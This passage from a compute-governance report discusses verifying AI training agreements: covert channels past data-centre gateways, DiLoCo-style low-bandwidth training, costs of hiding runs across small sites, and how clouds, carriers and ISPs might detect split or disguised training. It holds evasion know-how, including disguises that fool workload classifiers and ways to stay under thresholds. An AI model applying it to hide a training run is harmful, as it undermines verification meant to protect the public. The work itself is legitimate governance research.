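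Tamper-evident enclosures are meant to show whether someone has opened or altered a device after its installation, but they do not show that the chip inside had not already been compromised. Cankaya doubts that any seal will soon be reliable against a state whose abilities are unknown, and wants cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment continuously. The Secure Gateway Device needs this protection too, because the operator could otherwise replace the verifier's processor or run a cable around it. Enclosures are therefore best used as an extra layer of protection for the gateway.

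So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation processed about 39 Mb/s, roughly 1/2,600 of the capacity of one 100 Gb/s link. *Fingerprinting* cites an earlier device that cleaned packet headers at 100 Gb/s, but everyone involved had to trust that device. No one has yet tested hardware that works at high speed between parties who distrust each other.

### Covert channels and unexplained chip time

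Some covert channels would remain even with a working gateway. nacicankaya estimates that an operator could send about 100 bits per second unnoticed through the edge taps of a site with 100,000 accelerators. This is a rough guess that nobody has tested against real traffic. nacicankaya calls the size of these channels the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps alone are enough.

At 100 bits per second, sending out the weights of DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per parameter would take about 1,700 years, so a secretly trained model would in effect have to stay in the building. The same channel could still carry about 1 MB a day, roughly the text of a long book, so an operator could get short results out.

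This low estimate assumes that the verifier can work out what the outputs should have been. If re-running remains inexact, *Fingerprinting* puts the worst case at about 40 Mb/s for a site with 200,000 accelerators, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. That figure assumes a fully busy site where the operator controls every output, but the gap between the two estimates still makes exact re-running one of the most valuable improvements to the scheme.

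Both figures cover only the monitored cables. The site also needs physical protection against other channels for sending information. Cankaya considers it more realistic to hold these channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. The isolated cluster needs stricter protection because it holds the operator's secrets next to computers that the verifier controls, and even a few leaked bits could matter. It might fill only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

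Because short results can escape, the verifier also needs to account for chip time. Re-running a job shows how much computing it needed, and the verifier can compare the total for all declared jobs with what the hardware could have done. Suppose 5% of the capacity of a site with 100,000 accelerators is unexplained. That is equivalent to 5,000 accelerators, which would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A rough account therefore can't rule out a large training run.

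An honest operator also has idle accelerators when demand is low, so the verifier needs a way to confirm that they are idle. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it within a short deadline. A machine that answers correctly and on time has little memory left for a hidden job. Filling a whole pod's fast memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours, so operators would probably accept such checks only occasionally. The verifier would also have to make sure the answers did not come from a neighbouring server, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can do this.

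## Training over slow links

Low-communication training makes both traffic monitoring and bandwidth caps less effective. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names two groups that could use it: large cloud companies with clusters in several places, and communities that train a model together over the internet. A developer trying to evade an agreement might fall between the two, spreading one large run over many sites that each look too small to matter.

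### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is the best-known method. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on many separate devices. Each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and uses its own share of the training data.
2. Each copy trains alone for *H* local steps with an ordinary training algorithm.
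3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives one difference per parameter.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second algorithm uses the average to change the starting parameters. This is the outer update. Every site loads the result, and the next round begins.

Suppose two sites start with a parameter at 1.00 and finish their local steps at 0.90 and 0.94. The parameter fell by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08. Plain averaging would set it to 0.92. DiLoCo instead treats the 0.08 as a gradient and adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If earlier rounds also lowered the parameter, it may drop below 0.92. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain averaging, which performed poorly.

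Sites exchange data only once per round, but each site still needs fast links between its own accelerators and enough memory for a complete copy of the model.

*H* cannot grow without limit either. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), averaging model copies that have drifted apart is a worse substitute for the update that closely synchronised training would have produced. Reducing traffic this way therefore lowers the model's quality somewhat.

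### How much data each copy exchanges

An uncompressed update for a model with *P* parameters takes up *Pb* bytes, where *b* is the number of bytes per parameter. Compressing it by a factor of *c* leaves *Pb*/*c*. Each copy sends one update and receives the combined result, so an exchange moves twice that amount. There is one exchange every *H* steps, and each step takes *t* seconds, which gives

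average traffic per copy = 2*Pb* / (*cHt*)

This adds both directions together and assumes that a server combines the updates. Passing them around a ring would nearly double it.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, which trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Each site had at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 accelerators and trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. It then sent only the 64 largest differences from each block of 4,096. Each difference took two bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 it would take at four bytes per value, a 146-fold reduction.

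With these settings, the formula gives 3.3 MB/s, or 27 Mb/s. The table compares this with the same run without either saving, and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier run in which the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet. Compression is relative to four bytes per parameter.

| Run | Compression | Steps between exchanges | Seconds per step | Average traffic per copy |
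|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B without savings | None | 1 | 40 | 116 Gb/s |
| INTELLECT-1 | 4-fold | 100 | 23 | 70 Mb/s |
| Covenant-72B | 146-fold | 30 | 40 | 27 Mb/s |

The actual traffic in Covenant-72B was much higher than 27 Mb/s, because no server combined the updates. Each site uploaded its own update of about 2 GB to cloud storage and downloaded everyone else's. With 20 sites, each one received about 38 GB per round. Over a whole round, each site sent an average of about 13 Mb/s and received about 240 Mb/s. The amount received grows with the number of sites, so this design would become awkward with hundreds of them.

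The published timings do not quite fit these amounts. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds on average, with uploads limited to 110 Mb/s and downloads to 500 Mb/s. But at those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes about 145 seconds and downloading 38 GB takes about 10 minutes. Perhaps some sites had faster connections, or part of the transfer happened outside the 70 seconds. The reported figure of 94.5% of time spent computing is therefore probably too high for a site limited to these speeds.

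The effect of a bandwidth cap on a run like this would depend heavily on the cap's level. Under the 1 Gb/s cap in Lucid Computing's design, a site could download 38 GB in five minutes while it computed the next round. At 1 MB/s, the threshold from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, the download would take over 10 hours and make training about 30 times slower. At Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s, training would be about 250 times slower. If a server combined the updates and sent back only 2 GB, training would be less than 2 times slower at 1 MB/s and about 13 times slower at 1 Mb/s.

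Scher and Thiergart assumed that a violator could cut traffic 10,000-fold compared with two-byte gradients. Covenant-72B, the best large demonstration as of early 2026, cut it about 2,200-fold on the same basis, so their assumption was still cautious. The run is also evidence that strong compression works for training a large model from scratch, not only for fine-tuning.

### What the savings cost in quality

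The first experiments used very small models. In the main 2023 test, eight copies of a model with 150 million parameters exchanged updates every 500 steps. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In another test, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

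Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how the penalty changes with model size. They tuned DiLoCo and ordinary training separately at seven model sizes, with DiLoCo's copies exchanging updates every 30 steps. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss (its average prediction error) was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at the largest of these sizes. It also did better in two further runs, at 4 and 10 billion parameters.

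Even a 1.1% increase in loss takes a lot of computing to make up. From these results, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computing as one in a single data centre. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and the experiments behind it used at most eight copies.

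*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduced the traffic further. Sites exchange a few layers at a time instead of the whole model, continue training while the data travel, and send each difference as a 4-bit number. After 250 billion tokens, a billion-parameter model reached the same loss as with ordinary training, although the copies exchanged 11 TB instead of 4,418 TB. With a 1 Gb/s link, the run would take an estimated 9 hours instead of 1,097.

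Sending a few layers at a time also makes the traffic harder to recognise. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor flagged a DiLoCo run by its tall traffic spikes, and this method cut the peaks eightfold in the billion-parameter test. The method does not reduce total traffic, so a limit on bytes per hour would still count all the data.

In simulations of low-communication training, sites needed 1 to 5 Gb/s to spend 95% of their time computing, whether the model had 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters. Larger models have bigger updates, but each step also takes longer, which leaves more time to send the updates. Ordinary training needed 100 to 300 Gb/s.

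The table compares the main results. Each row gives the largest model in that work, but the quality comparison may come from a smaller one.

| Work | Largest model (parameters) | Copies | Steps between exchanges | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 400 million | 8 in the main test | 500 | Slightly better than ordinary training at 150 million |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 4 billion | 2 | 30 or 100 | Equal at 1 billion |
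| Scaling-law study (2025) | 10 billion | Up to 8 | 30 | 1.1% higher loss with 8 copies at 2.4 billion |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | About equal |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | Similar to older models of its size |

The largest runs exchange updates far more often than the first experiments did, and reduce traffic mainly by compressing those updates. This is mildly reassuring for anyone designing a traffic cap, which would be least effective if copies of a model could train for thousands of steps between exchanges.

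Compression has improved faster. In 2025, Douillard and colleagues found that leaving out some of the differences harmed the model, but rounding them to four bits did not. The sites training Covenant-72B left out more than 98% of the differences but avoided most of the harm, because each site recorded what it had not sent and added it to later updates, so small changes were eventually sent.

Training Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. LLaMA-2-70B had nearly twice as much training text, but it dates from 2023, and newer data and training methods may have helped Covenant-72B. Without a comparable model trained on the same data in one data centre, nobody can tell how much the slow links reduced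 Covenant-72B's quality.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) described Covenant-72B in May 2026 as the largest published run based on DiLoCo, and no larger one seems to have appeared in the research literature since. It is still small by the standards of frontier training. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is 21 times the computation it used. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the computation behind Grok 4, a model xAI released that year. If frontier training has continued to grow fivefold each year, the largest runs now use several thousand times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

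### Losing sites during a run

The original DiLoCo makes every copy of the model wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) removes this requirement. Each copy trains at its own pace and sends pieces of its parameters to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser can proceed once one copy has sent its piece, but waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to copies that have processed more data. A copy that drops out misses some updates and catches up when it returns.

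The team tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that one failed every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips used 58% of the available chip time productively, compared with 88% for training with eight decoupled copies. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on text tests (69.7 and 69.8). The failures were simulated on roughly a thousand real chips, so the quality results are stronger evidence than the efficiency figures for a million chips.

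Copies can also run on different generations of chips. In one test, the slowest copies were at least 18% behind the fastest. When all the copies waited for each other, they used 84% of the available time. Without waiting, they used all of it, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4. A short grace period for late copies restored the score without wasting time. The team also added copies partway through a run, which cut training time by up to 38% with no clear loss of quality.

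These results make enforcement harder. If inspectors find and shut down one of 20 equal sites, the operator loses about 5% of its computing and the run continues. A changing group of sites has already trained Covenant-72B, with an average of 17 contributing to each update and at least 70 taking part over the run.

A synchroniser or shared storage service is a more vulnerable point, because losing it would interrupt every site until the operator replaced it. But DiLoCo can run without one, because copies can exchange updates directly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further and lets the copies differ slightly instead of bringing them into exact agreement. It reports results comparable or very close to DiLoCo's, and better tolerance of failed connections.

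### What a large run would cost at different speeds

Rahman simulated a developer who wants to exceed a training threshold without registering any hardware. One proposed agreement would require registration above 16 H100-equivalents, so the developer keeps every site at or below that level. The run can last about two years. The table gives the lowest hardware cost for a distributed run equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a single data centre.

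| Bandwidth at each site | Hardware cost | Cost relative to 1 Gb/s | FLOP after adjusting for model quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | $13 million | 1 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 300 Mb/s | $19 million | 1.4 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 Mb/s | $31 million | 2.4 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 Mb/s | $119 million | 9 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 Mb/s | $2.8 billion | 216 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

To get from the arithmetic the chips perform to its worth in a single data centre, the simulation multiplies by an efficiency

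η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

where each factor is at most 1:

- η_H is the loss from training alone between exchanges. It equals 1 − α log₁₀ *H*, and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 local steps reduce efficiency to about 0.91.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
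- η_rep is the loss from averaging copies that have learned different things. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest loss in most of the runs.
- η_act applies only if a single copy is split between sites. It is the loss from compressing the activations that then have to travel over the internet.

At 100 Mb/s, the overall efficiency is 0.37, so the chips have to perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to achieve the equivalent of 10²⁵. A law that counted operations performed would therefore apply to this run well before it reached its goal.

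The last column of the table adjusts for model size. The model has to fit into a small site's memory, so it is often smaller than would be ideal for the amount of computation used. A better-proportioned model could reach the same quality with less computation. At 100 Mb/s, the adjustment factor is about 0.63, which leaves 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The runs therefore do not produce equally good models, and the most expensive run produces the best one. Per unit of quality-adjusted computation, 10 Mb/s costs about 130 times as much as 1 Gb/s, compared with 216 times without the adjustment.

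These figures go far beyond any experiment. Rahman fitted the main factors to runs with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, published after the first version of the simulator, confirmed that sites can spend nearly all their time computing. It also compressed updates by much more than the factor of 16 Rahman had originally assumed. But it used only 20 copies, so it is weak evidence about the penalty for using hundreds.

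The figure for 10 Mb/s is the least certain. At that speed, the cheapest design in the simulation splits each copy of the model between sites, and its cost depends on how well activations compress. Conservative assumptions reduce the quality-adjusted computing of one very large run of this kind by 49%.

Compression could also work better than expected. Epoch AI describes work by Pluralis Research, which shrank activations up to 100-fold while training a model with 8 billion parameters. Lucid Computing assumed only fourfold compression when it estimated that its cap would slow training 380-fold. If 100-fold compression worked on models with several trillion parameters, which nobody has demonstrated, the same formula would give a slowdown of about 15-fold.

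Rahman acknowledges three assumptions that favour the violator. The first is that there is always enough good training data, which for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP means tens of trillions of different tokens. The second is that all sites finish their work at the same time, though the methods in the previous subsection make this matter less. The third is that the developer is willing to keep a secret operation going for two years, during which an informant or an inspection could expose it.

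The two-year limit comes from a model in which a run that lasts too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better technology. The longest sensible run time equals one divided by the combined growth rate of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's pace this is about four and a half months, but an agreement that slowed progress could extend it to 740 days. Finishing in six months would take at least four times as much hardware. At 100 Mb/s, that would raise the cost from $31 million to over $120 million, which many companies and any large state could still afford. The simulation counts only hardware, so electricity, buildings and staff would add to this cost.

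Some of the other assumptions understate what a violator could achieve. For example, Rahman counts a smaller-than-ideal model as a loss, but developers often choose one because it is cheaper to run after training.

Despite the uncertainty, it seems clear that ordinary internet speeds do not prevent this kind of training. Average broadband speeds in April 2026 were 310 Mb/s for downloads and 57 Mb/s for uploads in the United States, and 207 and 47 Mb/s in China. At either country's average speeds, Rahman estimates that training would cost between $30 million and $35 million, about three times as much as training in one place. The cost rises steeply only at about 30 Mb/s and below. To raise the cost steeply, a government would have to limit connections to speeds far below those households already use, which Rahman considers politically unrealistic.

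A bandwidth cap between pods in a declared data centre is more promising, because the verifier can inspect the wiring and the cap would not disrupt other users. Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s cap is a tenth of the slowest speed in the table. However, the efficiency losses in the table do not apply directly to such a facility. A pod of 72 or 128 modern accelerators can hold a much larger model than one of Rahman's sites, so the developer would need fewer copies of the model and lose less efficiency.

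### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI (December 2025) expects bandwidth to be less of an obstacle than the supply of accelerators. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) by ordinary methods over a 60 Mb/s connection would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent exchanging gradients. Covenant-72B combines 30 local steps with 146-fold compression, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 4,380. That would reduce the training time to about 14 months, if a server combined the updates and each site was fast enough to keep up.

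Reinforcement learning suits slow links even better, since most of the work is generating attempts. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model over the internet. More than 800 nodes took part, and those that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that trained on them. Because the run started from an existing model, it is not evidence that anyone could train one from scratch this way.

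Epoch AI finds that the computing used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because someone has to supply the accelerators. It estimates how large that supply could become from two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, a 100-day run would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money could buy enough AI hardware for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

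Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, which would sustain the recent growth for another three to six years. It considers training at frontier scale over the internet technically feasible but unlikely this decade. Large companies have little reason to try it, since they can afford data centres, which are more efficient.

That forecast is about open projects that have to attract volunteers or paying participants. A state or rich company hiding a run could buy its own hardware, as in Rahman's simulation, and an agreement restricting large data centres would give it a reason to accept the inefficiency. A run could also violate the agreement without being as large as frontier runs. A 20-fold increase from Covenant-72B would bring internet training to about 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take only a year at the recent rate of growth.

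## Looking for distributed training across clouds and the public internet

A training run spread over many sites still needs accelerators and a network to carry its updates. A cloud company might notice the run if the developer rents the machines, and a carrier might notice it if the developer leases lines between its sites on the carrier's fibre. Otherwise the updates travel through ordinary internet providers. Cloud companies, carriers and internet providers keep very different records.

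| Observer | What it can record | What it usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Who rents which machines and for how long, bandwidth between machines, data sent in and out | The customer's code and data, or what the customer rents elsewhere |
| Carrier | Who leases which fibre, where it ends, how much it could carry | What the computers at each end are doing |
| Internet provider | Volume, timing and the addresses at each end | The content of encrypted traffic, or the hardware at an address |

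### Training runs split between cloud accounts

A developer could try to stay under a legal threshold by cutting one large run into smaller jobs, a practice called compute structuring. The name comes from finance, where people split up a large payment so that no part of it has to be reported. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, a run divided between one company's data centres is fairly easy to spot, because the company has all the records. When a run is divided between several companies, each has only some of the records.

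Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to combine the records. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that these companies verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Clouds already collect most of the necessary data, but they report only some of it. The method then works as follows:

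1. The cloud compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job above all three counts as training. A job above one or two counts as potential training. A job below all of them is cleared, unless the customer has declared it as training.
2. For each customer, the regulator collects all the jobs that were not cleared, from every cloud, and goes through every period in which they ran.
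3. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another.
4. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time, but only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. If the combined total exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed exceeds the method's own speed limit, inspectors take a closer look.

The limit for a single job has to be far below the legal threshold, because a developer could split a training run into smaller jobs. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ per job. A developer would then need more than 100 jobs to keep each one under the limit, and a job could still exceed the limit on speed or bandwidth.

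Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a frontier model would take at least three to four years to train and be out of date by the time it was finished. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years gives about 10¹⁸ per second, which is the theoretical peak of roughly 1,100 H100s. Any customer who rents more than that would be flagged, including companies that only run inference, and a single site with 200,000 accelerators has room for about 180 customers of that size. Seferis and Fist accept the false alarms because they think that few companies can afford to rent on this scale and that missing a training run would be worse. This position is harder to defend now that large inference services are more common.

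The argument that a developer cannot hide a training run by splitting it into sequential jobs is convincing, because splitting the run does not change its total computation. Seferis and Fist also point out that a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs. However, the method adds up jobs by customer identity, so if a developer rents through several companies, the total is only as reliable as the identity checks meant to reveal their common owner.

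Jobs that run in parallel are harder to connect. Seferis and Fist admit that their method fails if the parts of a run exchange almost no data, but they argue that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave enough to detect. Their argument depends on the limit in step 4, which they would estimate by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety.

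For a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, with 10-second steps over 90 days, each copy would normally send about a million terabytes. A limit a thousand times lower would be 1,000 TB. With the savings achieved in Covenant-72B, a copy would send only about 470 TB and stay under that limit. A limit of 100 TB would catch it, but that averages only 100 Mb/s over 90 days, and many businesses that move data between clouds would exceed it. Seferis and Fist did not test their algorithms on real cloud records, so there are no error rates to show whether any limit would work well.

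They also expect the exchanges to stand out because they are regular. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* is less confident about this. INTELLECT-1's sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the interval. The paper also suggests looking at how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which addresses, but describes this as difficult unless cloud providers share information. The addresses may not belong to another training site. Covenant-72B's sites exchanged updates through cloud storage, so a record of one site's traffic would have led first to a storage company.

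### Recognising training on rented machines

The scheme depends on each cloud correctly classifying the jobs on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence against split runs fails if customers can disguise training as something else. But customers control only the software they run, not the hardware or the system underneath, so they cannot falsify the cloud's own measurements of power draw and chip activity.

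According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who try to fool them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, published in September 2026, reports such a test. Physical side channels are signals that hardware gives off as it works, such as changes in power draw. The paper's classifier first decides whether a job is AI and then whether it is training or inference. The researchers set its threshold so that it did not label any of their genuine inference or non-AI jobs as training.

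The classifier recognised 94 to 100% of undisguised training. It was then tested against four disguises. One of these, called dilution, was detected 80 to 100% of the time, and at least 99% of the time after the classifier was hardened. Diluted LoRA fine-tuning was much harder to detect, and hardening raised its detection rate from 30–74% to 48–88%. The classifier had more trouble with unfamiliar disguises than with unfamiliar models, which is a problem for a cloud that has never encountered the disguise a customer is using.

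Disguises reduce the customer's training speed by 28% to 69%, so a 100-day run would take between 140 and 330 days. The delay is substantial, but the run would still finish within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow a developer who wants a competitive model.

So a cloud company can make split training slower and riskier, and it probably has the best records of the three observers. But it can only hinder or report developers who rent its accelerators, not those who own their own.

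### Dedicated fibre between data centres

An owner with several large sites may connect them with its own fibre or fibre leased from a carrier. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes an extreme case, in which data centres next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The data centres would use 10 GW in total, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect them in a ring.

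The sites use ordinary data parallelism and synchronise after every step. Each step takes about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI wants the gradient exchange to take no more than 5% of that, or roughly 250 milliseconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients total 144 TB, so every link between neighbouring sites must carry 6 Pb/s (6 million Gb/s) in each direction. This requires about 120 pairs of fibres with 64 wavelengths each. With that capacity, an exchange takes 220 milliseconds.

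The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and its installation and $120 million for switches. This is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, so the price would not stop a company from building it. Epoch AI expects permits and engineering to be bigger problems, and thinks companies will prefer single large campuses until they run short of power.

A cable with 120 fibre pairs that ends at a data centre is very hard to hide from the company that laid it. Depending on the contract, the carrier may run the equipment at each end, in which case it could measure a burst of traffic lasting about a fifth of a second every five seconds. If the customer leases dark fibre (unused strands that it connects to its own equipment), the carrier knows the route and the number of strands but not the traffic.

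Smaller networks of this kind already exist. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes dedicated fibre that lets data centres in different states train one model together. Some of the fibre is new, and some is older cable that Microsoft acquired and repurposed. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company added more than 120,000 fibre miles across the United States in a year.

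Fibre miles count every strand in a cable, so they make a network sound longer than it is. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reports that the carrier Zayo has 32 million fibre miles on 224,000 miles of routes. That is about 140 strands per mile of route. By the same count, Epoch AI's design would need about 716,000 fibre miles, six times what Microsoft added.

DriveNets (2026), which sells networking equipment, says it has joined two clusters of H200 accelerators 52 miles apart at 111.2 Tb/s. It calls this the first commercial deployment of its kind, although Microsoft had announced its own multi-site system eight months earlier. At 800 Gb/s per wavelength and 64 wavelengths per fibre pair, the connection would fit on three fibre pairs. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google has introduced a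 network called Virgo for work that needs more space and power than one data centre has, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for similar uses.

The largest companies are openly building fast links between data centres, so such a link is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Carriers' records are more useful for checking what a company has declared. If it has declared two sites but leases a large cable to a third address, inspectors have a good reason to visit that address. The records could also show that several declared sites work as one cluster.

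Whether a regulator can get these records, though, depends on who holds them. Zayo will build, own and run more than 8,000 miles of new fibre-optic cable, with Nvidia as one of several customers, so a regulator could ask Zayo what each customer leases. For Microsoft's dedicated network, Microsoft may be the only source. A government that was breaking an agreement could probably stop its national carriers from disclosing their records.

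Low-communication training reduces the need for such cables. With synchronisation after every step, each link in Epoch AI's design would carry about 240 Tb/s on average. If Covenant-72B's communication savings worked for a model a thousand times larger, which nobody has shown, the average would fall to about 110 Gb/s. That would fit on one of the design's 7,680 wavelengths, and carriers sell such connections to ordinary businesses.

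### What an internet provider could notice

A developer who keeps every site small does not need dedicated fibre. In Rahman's simulations, a run can exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site and less than 40 Mb/s of traffic. Most internet traffic is now encrypted, so a provider would have to recognise the run from how much data each site sends, when, and to which addresses.

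Rahman compares the 40 Mb/s with average American broadband speeds and concludes that the traffic would not stand out. This slightly understates how noticeable it would be in a home, because most households use their full speed only briefly, while a steady 40 Mb/s adds up to about 13 TB a month, a lot for a home. That volume would be unremarkable for an office, a school or a small hosting company, and a developer who can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on hardware at each node can also afford to rent office space.

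The other signs are no more reliable. In ordinary gradient synchronisation, sites send and receive similar amounts of data, which is unusual for a home connection. But each site in Covenant-72B's largest rounds received about 19 times as much as it sent, which looks more like video streaming. Nodes with spare bandwidth can also vary their timing without slowing the training, according to Rahman, and intermediate servers can make it harder to trace one node to the others. He thinks that more research is needed but that the violator has the advantage.

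Security researchers have had some success with similar problems using flow records, which list who exchanged data with whom, when and how much, but not what the data was. One such problem is detecting peer-to-peer botnets, which are groups of infected computers that pass instructions to each other without a central server. This makes them look a bit like a training run without one. Researchers often test a detector by running captured malware in a laboratory, mixing its traffic into a recording from a university or company network, and counting how many infected machines the detector finds and how many uninfected ones it flags. Cryptocurrency mining can also leave a recognisable trace, because many miners stay connected for days to a shared server that hands out work.

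There is reason to doubt that these results would carry over. Researchers can capture a botnet's software and learn its traffic from thousands of nearly identical copies, while a secret training run may be the only one of its kind. Many miners connect to publicly known servers using a published protocol. A university network has far fewer ordinary users whose traffic a detector could mistake for its target than a national provider's network does. A detector tested there also doesn't face a developer with the resources to design traffic that evades it.

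Searching a whole country also produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a country's 100 million internet connections belong to training nodes, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise about 100,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones, so at most one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If staff spent an hour on each alarm, checking them all would take about 50 person-years.

The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million for half of the alarms to be real. Rahman's cheapest run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 100 Mb/s uses only 34 nodes, which cuts the odds that an alarm is real to about a third. Running a second test on the flagged connections would help only if its errors were different from the first test's, and heavy users who set off false alarms in one test would probably set them off in another.

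A better approach would be to look for groups of connections that become busy together, as some botnet detectors do, since innocent users are less likely to match as a group. But the nodes could be in many countries and use many providers, so somebody would have to combine all the providers' records. The combined records would show who communicates with whom across whole populations, which would be a serious intrusion on privacy for a method that may not work.

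If chip sales records narrowed the search to 10,000 addresses, including all 100 nodes, the same detector would raise only about 10 false alarms. Traffic records are therefore much more promising for checking addresses already under suspicion than for finding suspects in the first place.

### How Rahman ranks the alternatives

Rahman compares six ways to stop a developer from hiding a run across many small sites. He rates each by judgement, not measurement, and assumes that a government has put it in place. "Burden" means the burden on everyone who is not training in secret.

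| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps on public connections | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
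| Registration above a memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The "high" rating for caps can be misleading, because Rahman calls them likely ineffective elsewhere in the same paper. Very slow connections would make this kind of training expensive, but nobody can audit every broadband customer, and the cap would also slow household connections.

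The measures he recommends rely on a distributed run needing more chips and more people than a run in one data centre. It needs more chips because it is less efficient, and that makes it harder to keep them out of a registry that covers most of the world's supply. It needs more people to buy, install and repair equipment at hundreds of sites, and any of them could report it. A registry with location checks is less useful against chips already in use, because many of them lack the features it needs.

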